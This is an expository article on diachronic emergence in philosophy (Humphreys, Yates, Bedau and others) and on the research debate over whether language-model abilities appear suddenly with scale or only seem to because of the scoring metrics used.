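# Diachronic emergence and sudden capability jumps in AI scaling

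## What diachronic emergence means

Diachronic emergence is the appearance of something new through a process in time. Philosophers contrast it with synchronic emergence, a relation between a whole and its parts at a single moment. The distinction belongs to an old debate about whether chemistry, life and mind are more than their underlying physics. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues applied the word "emergent" to abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, and researchers have disputed ever since whether such abilities really appear suddenly. Whether a sudden appearance would be emergence in the philosophical sense is a separate question, and a difficult one because philosophers use the term in several senses.

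In nearly all of those senses, an emergent thing depends on something else, its base, yet is distinct from that base or partly independent of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses a tornado as an example. At any moment the tornado depends on the dust and debris in it, but its identity doesn't depend on any particular speck, and a meteorologist can understand it without knowing any particle physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes introduced the term in 1875 for effects that nobody can calculate by adding up their causes. Lewes would have called the weight of a table "resultant", because it is the sum of the weights of the table's parts, but he thought mental properties were emergent.

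### One mob, two readings

Philosophers of mind have mostly worked with the synchronic kind. A thought and the brain activity beneath it exist together, and the puzzle is what the thought has that the brain activity lacks. On the diachronic picture the base comes first and the emergent thing later. The two can come apart: if God had made the world a moment ago exactly as it now is, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it could contain synchronically emergent features that had never emerged from anything earlier. (Some resist so clean a split. Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, argued that emergence always has both sides.)

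In *Transformational Emergence*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys described a mob both synchronically and diachronically. The synchronic description has two levels, the individuals and the group. Violence belongs to the group as a whole, and the question is how that property relates to the members' psychology at the same moment. In the diachronic description, ordinarily rational people assemble, interact, and become irrational and violent, following the patterns of abnormal psychology. The group's violence then plausibly reduces to the properties of its violent members, but the later crowd does not reduce to the earlier, rational individuals.

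Diachronic emergence locates novelty in change over time rather than in a difference between levels, which helps it answer Jaegwon Kim's best-known objection to synchronic emergence. Kim argues that if an emergent property depends on a physical state, and that state is already enough to cause whatever happens next, then the property either causes nothing or is a redundant second cause. This argument requires the state and the property to be present at the same time, so it doesn't apply where the state has turned into the emergent thing and only one candidate cause remains.

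### Generative atomism and its failure

Humphreys developed his general account, published as a book in 2016, in contrast to a view he called generative atomism. On this view, a domain has "atoms", basic items whose essential properties never change, and a fixed set of laws. Together, these determine everything that a system in the domain is and does. The atoms need not be those of physics. In *Emergence*, a critical notice of the book, Yates (2018) gives the example of a human being, who counts as an atom of common-sense psychology with respect to belief because no part of a person has beliefs. Where generative atomism holds, someone who knew everything about the atoms and laws could in principle predict and explain the whole system.

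It fails if the atoms change in their essential properties, either by interacting or simply by becoming part of something larger. Humphreys called this transformational emergence. A basic item of a domain becomes a different kind of item, with at least one new property and under different laws. In the limiting case, fusion, two items merge and no longer exist separately. Humphreys believed this happens in quantum entanglement, where a pair of particles can have a definite joint state although neither has a definite state of its own.

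Humphreys also gave positive criteria for emergence. Emergence is a relation, so a full claim always has the form "B emerges from A". What emerges must also show at least some of novelty, autonomy and holism. Autonomy means independence from the base, as when a mob stays the same mob while people join and leave. Holism means that a whole has properties its members could not have in isolation. An emergent entity need not have all three features, since the mob lacks holism on the diachronic reading and Humphreys still uses it as an illustration.

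Humphreys defines an entity E as novel with respect to a domain D if and only if E lies outside the closure of D under some criterion C that is appropriate for D. The closure of a collection is everything one can reach from it by a given operation. For example, adding positive whole numbers only gives more positive whole numbers, so one half is novel relative to them under addition. It is not novel under division, because dividing one by two gives one half. If C is deduction, anything that nobody could deduce from facts about D is novel. If C is causation, something is novel if it has causal relations with members of D without being a member itself. Onnis (2020) explains in the doctoral thesis *Emergence* that, under the criterion that matters most for transformation, entities of a new type are novel if at least one law applies to them that does not apply to the entities in D.

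Humphreys distinguished three kinds of emergence, each with its own criterion. Ontological emergence is novelty in the world itself, regardless of what anyone knows. In inferential emergence, the later or larger facts cannot be deduced from knowledge of the base by any available method. In conceptual emergence, scientists need new concepts to describe what they find, such as "flocking" for birds or "rigidity" for solids. Onnis points out that inferential and conceptual emergence carry no metaphysical commitment on their own. A phenomenon can surprise everyone and require a new vocabulary without any change in the basic items and laws.

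### Why the muon and not the mob

For a case of ontological emergence, Humphreys went to particle physics. A muon resembles an electron, with the same charge and about two hundred times the mass. In the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, it has no parts. It lasts about two microseconds and then, most often, gives way to three other particles:

$$\mu^- \to e^- + \bar{\nu}_e + \nu_\mu$$

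that is, an electron, an electron antineutrino and a muon neutrino. The argument hangs on the absence of parts. When a water molecule breaks up, the hydrogen and oxygen were in it beforehand, so an atomist can describe the event as a rearrangement. There was no electron inside the muon. One basic item has become other basic items, under the influence of the weak interaction.

Humphreys, in *The Origin of the Universe Argument*, checked muon decay against the criteria for emergence. The products arise from the muon, are autonomous of it, and have distinctively different properties; the electron, for example, is stable. There is no holism, change of level or downward causation. The transition is not lawless, because conservation laws limit what the decay can produce. The muon has one unit of muon-type lepton number and none of electron-type. After the decay, the muon neutrino carries the muon-type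 unit, while the electron-type numbers of the electron and its antineutrino cancel to zero.

The mob resembles the muon case, but Humphreys treats it only as a motivating example, because people have parts. A neuroscientist may one day explain how a calm person becomes a rioter by changes in the firing of neurons that remain ordinary neurons throughout. Generative atomism would then fail for everyday psychology but hold at the level of neurons. Ontological emergence requires that atomism fail outright, with no more basic theory in which unchanging items account for the transformation. If the Standard Model is the final theory of muons, there is no more basic theory of them.

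Whether muon decay counts as emergence also depends on where one draws the boundary of the domain. If the domain is muons alone, electrons fall outside it, but if it is everything the Standard Model covers, a single theory describes the muon, its decay products and the decay itself. A similar problem arises in Checkers World, a toy universe that Humphreys describes in *Two Types of Fundamentality*. Black and white particles move diagonally forward and annihilate one another as in the board game. When one reaches the far edge, it turns into a particle of a new colour, which can also move backward. An observer who knew all the laws of black and white particles could predict the change of colour but would still have to watch the new particles to learn how they behave. A reader objected that a complete description of the black and white particles must include what they turn into and what happens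 then, in which case nothing new has been added.

Humphreys conceded that one could describe all the later behaviour as dispositions of the early particles, but replied that the later facts would then depend on those hidden dispositions rather than on anything the early particles manifestly do. This reply is reasonable, though it makes novelty depend on how much one includes in the description of the base. Philosophers call the general difficulty the collapse objection, because if the base is credited with enough latent powers, any supposedly new power collapses into it. Another reader asked about particles that pop into existence at random, and Humphreys answered that spontaneous events do not count. The new entity has to result from a transformation of an earlier one, which he tied to a change in essential properties. Without such a change, there is probably only ordinary causation.

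### Yates' objections

Yates admires the account but doubts that it delivers what Humphreys wanted from it. Samuel Alexander, one of the early British emergentists, held that people must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", as facts that admit no explanation. Humphreys claimed that transformational emergence needs no such attitude, because the transformed members explain the new features of the whole. Yates replies that the account still requires natural piety, but toward the changes in the members. If the mob were ontologically emergent, then by Humphreys' own condition, nothing about neurons would fully explain why the individuals changed. Those changes would explain the riot, but we would have to accept them as brute facts.

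The muon example has the same problem. Humphreys had said that physicists understand muon decay well and that the emergence is therefore explained. Yates seems right that conservation laws only restrict what a muon can turn into, and don't explain why a thing without parts should turn into other things at all. He adds that many physicists regard the Standard Model as an approximation to some deeper theory, and suspects that brute transformations like this one are a good part of the reason. If they find that theory, the muon may prove reducible too, as the mob did. Yates also asks why Humphreys did not settle for a relative notion of emergence, on which mobs are emergent with respect to ordinary psychology and reducible with respect to neuroscience. Humphreys already allowed that what counts as an atom varies with the theory, so this would have been a small change to his view.

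Ferromagnetism raises a different problem. Below a critical temperature, the magnetic dipoles in a piece of iron line up, and the iron stays magnetised without an outside field. The alignment spreads through local interactions between neighbouring dipoles, whose permanent properties don't change, so generative atomism seems to hold. But the magnet also seems to meet every positive criterion for emergence, and its novelty looks causal, since a magnet can do things that unaligned iron cannot. Humphreys wrote that diachronic ontological emergence can occur in systems with the central features of generative atomism, but hinted elsewhere that phase transitions might violate atomism, without explaining how. If magnets are ontologically emergent, ontological emergence doesn't require atomism to fail. If they are not, Yates asks what the label would add, given that a magnet already has the novelty,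 autonomy and holism. The same question arises for merely inferential emergence. Humphreys credited the patterns that form in the Greenberg–Hastings model, a simple grid simulation, with all the positive features, although the rules of the grid never change.

### Three other ways to define it

Alexandre Guay and Olivier Sartenaer adopted the name "transformational emergence" and tightened the condition on novelty. *Emergent Quasiparticles* (Guay and Sartenaer 2017) applies their version to a system that passes from a state S1 to a later state S2. Dependence requires a continuous process from S1 to S2, possibly a fully deterministic one, without any nonphysical influence. Novelty requires that S2 have entities, properties or powers that the laws governing S1 forbid, so that different laws govern S2.

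Guay and Sartenaer's example is the fractional quantum Hall effect. Physicists cool a conductor, apply a strong magnetic field and find that its sideways electrical resistance changes in steps, at values that the behaviour of independent electrons cannot explain. The standard explanation involves anyons, particle-like excitations that are neither fermions nor bosons, the two families of ordinary particles. Guay and Sartenaer argue that the best description of the later state is a version of quantum electrodynamics with two dimensions of space and one of time. Its equations contain a term that cannot exist in the version with three dimensions of space, and no continuous adjustment leads from one model to the other. Their claim is about how best to describe the dynamics, and they treat such a gap between models as the only evidence anyone could have for transformational emergence. A sceptic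 could therefore accept the gap between the models but deny that there is one in nature. Guay and Sartenaer called the resulting view "weakly ontological" in their earlier paper, *A New Look at Emergence* (2016).

Rueger (2000), in *Physical emergence, diachronic and synchronic*, gave an account of emergence that requires no change in basic items or laws. He considered dynamical systems, whose states evolve by a fixed rule with adjustable parameters. At most settings, a small change in a parameter alters the behaviour slightly. At certain critical settings, a small change produces behaviour of a different type, and Rueger defined novelty and irreducibility by such effects. For example, in a fluid between two cylinders turning at different speeds, rolling vortices form when the velocity gradient passes a critical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the diachronic version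 compares the earlier and later behaviour of a single system. Rueger described this as emergence in a weak sense. It requires much less than the muon decay example does and is far easier to test for.

Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale facts and rules, but only by simulation. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates this with cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour step by step according to the colours of their neighbours. The only way to find out what such a grid will look like after a thousand steps may be to run all thousand. An astronomer, by contrast, can compute an eclipse a century ahead without tracking the sun and moon through every night in between. Weak emergence is compatible with reduction, since the rules determine everything that happens in the system. But Bedau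 denied that it merely reflects human ignorance, because whether a shortcut exists is a fact about the system.

Humphreys concluded from this, in *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* (2008), that such emergence belongs to particular instances with particular histories, never to a type of pattern. Shores (2009) recounts his example in *Cellular Automata and Dynamic Emergence in Humphreys "Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence"*. An automaton settles, after many steps, into a stable bow-tie shape, and a rubber stamp carved with the same shape prints it on paper. The two patterns are identical, yet only the evolved one is emergent, because the stamp produced its copy all at once. The argument is persuasive, and Bedau's definition already contained its premise, since a simulation derives a state from the facts that led up to it.

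Humphreys also thought the definition was too broad. A grid that starts random and stays random may be just as impossible to predict without simulation, yet nothing interesting has emerged in it. He therefore required the emergent property to be non-random and distinct from any the system had at the start. He recognised that this requirement creates new problems. There is no sharp line between random and structured, and it is unclear when two patterns count as the same, such as two bow-ties of different colours. Shores quotes him as concluding that if the answer depends on the observer's purposes, then so does the emergence.

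### Time in early emergentism

Diachronic accounts may be closer to the original meaning of emergence than they appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that transformational accounts stretch the classical concept, and Sartenaer and Baysan (2021), in *Non-standard approaches to emergence*, group diachronic accounts among those that break with the canonical assumptions. But Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026), in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*, argue that the history has been misread. They rely mainly on Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the biologist who published *Emergent Evolution* in 1923 and held that evolution brings new properties into the world. They find in early emergentism a commitment to a productive conception of time, which the standard modern framework has lost. Hilbert (2026), in *The Non-Eternalist Roots of Emergence*, adds that the first emergentists took genuine novelty to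 be incompatible with eternalism, the view that past, present and future are all equally real. Morgan supports this reading better than C. D. Broad, who in 1925 defined emergence by whether anyone could deduce the properties of a whole from those of its parts, a test that makes no mention of time. Still, the objection that diachronic accounts misuse the word "emergence" is much weaker if Morgan, who helped make the word current, used it that way.

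### How developers train and scale a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers usually start with random weights, run the model on a huge collection of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probabilities of the pieces that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next piece, so a lower loss means better prediction. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test a series of them to see how one model changes. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different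 model. Scale is the size of the model and its training, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. They commonly study the effects of scale by comparing the scores of separately trained models of different sizes, rather than by following a single model as it grows.

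## Do abilities appear suddenly with scale, or does the metric make it seem so?

As language models get larger, they usually predict text a little better, and their loss falls along a curve that researchers can extrapolate over many orders of magnitude. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to tasks that break this pattern. On these tasks, models score no better than chance across a wide range of sizes, then much better beyond some size. The dispute that followed took place mostly in 2022 and 2023 and concerned models of that time, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which were far weaker than today's.

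### Flat, then rising

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They infer that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Their definition draws on a broader idea, that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. They adapted this idea from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that one can't understand a large aggregate of particles by extrapolating from a few, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. The analogy with language models is looser than it looks, because Anderson was comparing wholes with their parts, and a small language model is not a part of a large one.

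The evidence for sudden jumps includes curves that plot test scores against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (the individual additions and multiplications the hardware performs). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with the 13-billion-parameter model. LaMDA models rose sharply at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Each point on these curves is a separate model, so the curves don't show how any one model changed during training.

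The paper's best example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. They suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then scaled PaLM to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had suggested, and it beat chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted failure, and their results had misled even well-informed people.

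Such cases were common in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks to which hundreds of researchers contributed. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent, but found no clear trend in the types of task. A relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although the most famous examples come from those subjects. The threshold for an ability can also vary between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

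In an appendix to the paper, Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and measured the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity as in pretraining, on the correct answers. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the loss kept improving while the scores stayed near chance, so the smaller models were getting better in a way the scores didn't show.

Wei and colleagues still counted the six tasks as emergent, because the loss did not explain the jump or let them predict where it would happen. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score jumped. They judged all-or-nothing scoring to be at best an incomplete explanation. Scores on partial-credit metrics also jumped on the three written-answer tasks where they tried them, and many of the other jumps were on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps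 to credit.

### Ten tokens, all or nothing

In April 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed emergent abilities mainly to how researchers scored the models. They took "emergent" to mean sharp and unpredictable, and argued that the choice of metric could make smooth improvement appear to be both.

Their argument starts from tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

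$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The probability of getting a single token right is then $p = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$. If a correct answer has K tokens, and the errors are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is $p^K$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $K(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
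|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor, so these four models would be about evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Exact match stays near zero and then climbs, although nothing special happens to the models at that point.

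A small test and widely spaced model sizes also make the climb look more abrupt. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would more likely than not score zero. Without the two middle rows, the score jumps from 0.6% to 60%. GPT-3 had a similar gap, with no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. These figures don't show how accuracy changed between the last two sizes.

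Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the model only has to rank the options. The usual metric gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. If there are two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20.

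Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A mistake in carrying, for instance, may make several digits wrong. They claim only that the approximation has the same general shape as the published curves.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, as in earlier reports. The improvement looked gradual when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. A larger set of test questions then showed that, even under exact match, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly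 geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^K$ implies.

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This objection matters less because Schaeffer and colleagues needed edit distance only to show that outputs changed gradually, not to measure skill. A model that goes from getting no digits right to getting three out of four has changed, even though its answer is still wrong.

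Berti and colleagues make a stronger point about the larger test. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted its results on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% look flatter. The extra questions showed that the small models' ability was above zero, but the climb in percentage points is as steep as before. Four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, are also too few to establish that any curve is smooth.

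For their survey of BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a formula from the benchmark's creators. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the scores of successively larger models, the emergence score is

$$\pm\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The formula divides the total range by the size of a typical step, so a long flat stretch followed by one big rise gets a high value. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's task authors preferred, at most 5 showed possible emergence on any task. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent tasks that Wei had annotated by hand. There, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of them.

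According to Berti and colleagues, the survey counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. They object that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, which is the 85-point range divided by the median step of 10. The example is fair, though 8.5 is also below the range of 20 to 100 that they suggest might still qualify. Lowering the threshold enough to include it wouldn't help, because ten models that improve in equal steps get a 9. The formula therefore can't reliably identify jumps in short series at any threshold.

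The hand-annotated list avoids this problem but has one of its own. If most BIG-Bench tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade anyway, most jumps will turn up under those two metrics whatever causes them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics. They also warn that a search through some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families is likely to find a few jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is 88,000.)

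Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues dispute this result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them, so it also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter has 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues calculated what uniform guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues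 had divided each score by the number of options. Only the largest model did better than that. If the assumption is right, much of the smooth improvement came from changes in how the smaller models guessed.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried to create abrupt jumps in vision models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the count jumped. They got a similar result with models that classify handwritten characters when they gave a model credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer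 and colleagues conclude only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and that large language models may still have emergent ones.

### Does partial credit matter?

Wei replied the same year in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepting that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denying that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use to the person asking. Wei added that smoothness on some tasks doesn't imply smoothness on all of them. When LaMDA models transliterate from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink.

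In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that many abrupt curves come from measuring gradual improvement against a fixed threshold. As an athlete trains, for example, the height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Barak still thought it wrong to call all emergence a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. All-or-nothing scoring suits such tasks. This seems right, and Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed that the best metric may depend on what people care about.

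### Sharp, unpredictable, different in kind

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that performance rises sharply with scale, that nobody could have predicted the rise, and that the larger model differs in kind from the smaller ones.

How sharply performance rises with scale depends on the metric and, to some extent, on the axes and the choice of model sizes. GPT-3's improvement at four-digit addition was sharp when scored by exact match but gradual when scored by edit distance. Cases where a continuous metric also jumps remain unresolved. Later researchers have reported some of these, along with thresholds in pretraining loss and large differences between random seeds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

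A sharp rise can be predictable. Anyone who knew how p grows with scale could calculate the table's exact-match column in advance. Wei and colleagues' inference from "absent in smaller models" to "unpredictable" therefore holds only for someone who extrapolates from the small models' headline scores alone. Wei replied that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

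In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) rejected the switch to edit distance because it can't explain a rise in exact match, but they agreed that small tests can miss low success rates. They let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and estimated its success rate from the number of attempts. Small models that would ordinarily score zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size. From a series of smaller models, they predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code before they trained it, and came within 0.05%. However, 2.4 billion parameters is still small, and the method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide differences in ability. On some tasks, the success rate also accelerated faster than their formula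 allows.

Conversely, a smooth metric does not guarantee predictability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Its co-authors include all three people who wrote the mirage paper. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the correct answer was compared with the other options, and using the Brier score, which is a smooth metric, did not restore it.

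Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option on each question, as well as to the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three, it answers correctly, but if it puts all of it on one wrong option, it fails. This difficulty casts some doubt on Schaeffer's remark about artificial general intelligence, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

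Explaining a jump afterwards is also different from forecasting one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the mirage paper gives no way to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Barak notes that using the $p^K$ formula requires knowing which steps a task consists of, and researchers often don't know this for a task that no model can yet do.

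The claim that larger models differ in kind is the closest to Anderson's idea, and the score curves have the least bearing on it. A sudden jump doesn't establish such a difference, since Barak's athlete clears the hurdle without becoming a different kind of athlete, and the autoencoders "acquired" an ability when someone chose a cutoff. A network could also reorganise internally while its average error declined steadily, so a smooth curve doesn't settle the question either. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps they studied don't require a fundamental change in the models, but they didn't rule one out. Researchers have to look inside the networks to find out whether a model has changed in kind, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that a claim of emergence needs evidence of that sort.

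## Do the jumps survive smoother metrics, repeated runs and a look at training?

If right-or-wrong scoring produced all the jumps, a well-chosen continuous metric should remove them. Most of the early published curves also show only one training run at each model size, so a lucky run could look like an effect of scale. Researchers have since worked on both problems, and some have tracked individual models through training to see whether anything inside them changes as abruptly as their scores.

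### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks. Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of model size. This helps explain why abilities don't appear at a fixed size, since a small model can reach a given loss if it trains on enough text. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

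On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics, the threshold remained. The probability of the right answer began to rise only once the loss had fallen below it. The Brier score improved earlier, but no further than 0.75, the score for uniform guessing.

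Right-or-wrong scoring therefore doesn't explain the flat stretch on these exams. It might still explain the one on GSM8K, which Du and colleagues did not rescore. There a model reasons through several steps and gets credit only if its final answer matches exactly. What happens at the threshold is also less dramatic than the word "jump" suggests. Du and colleagues describe performance above chance as

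$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. Nothing prevents f from starting at zero, and they call the climb gradual. In that case the curve bends at η without a gap, and a model just past the threshold is barely better than one just short of it.

To connect this with jumps across models, they used a known scaling law. With the amount of training data fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N:

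$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Some model size therefore corresponds to a loss of η, and every smaller model scores at chance. But Du and colleagues saw the threshold only during training, in the checkpoints of three long runs. The 28 smaller models they trained from scratch all stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. The inference to model size is still reasonable, because the separately trained models fall on common curves on the eight easier benchmarks. However, the value 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

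### Many runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with 200 random seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped.

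Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If a slightly larger model raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, the mean rises only from about 43% to 52%, but the most common result changes from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size sees neither the mean nor the most common result. She has a 30% chance of getting a failure and then a success, which looks like a sudden gain of 85 points, and a 20% chance of getting them in the opposite order. About half the time she sees no change. In one experiment on a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found an abrupt rise with size for one seed and a nearly straight line for another.

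Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure that changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The two clusters remained, so exact-match scoring does not create them. The differences between runs are therefore real, even though the odds of success change gradually with size. The successful cluster itself appeared suddenly, when the models reached three layers or had two attention heads in each layer. (Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text.) Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still fail, so anyone who trained only one model per size would probably place the threshold too high.

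They found a similar split in grammar. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. The first, which is correct English, moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences where the rules give different answers, three-layer models tended to score around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models had settled on a rule, but not all on the same one.

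Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights. (For the larger model, the main text also gives 80 runs but an appendix gives 20.)

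| Share of MMLU in the mixture | Scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% (chance) or higher |
| Over 20% | All around or above 25% |

The larger model consistently scored around or above chance with a 10% share. At that share, the smaller model's loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text as a whole had only one peak.

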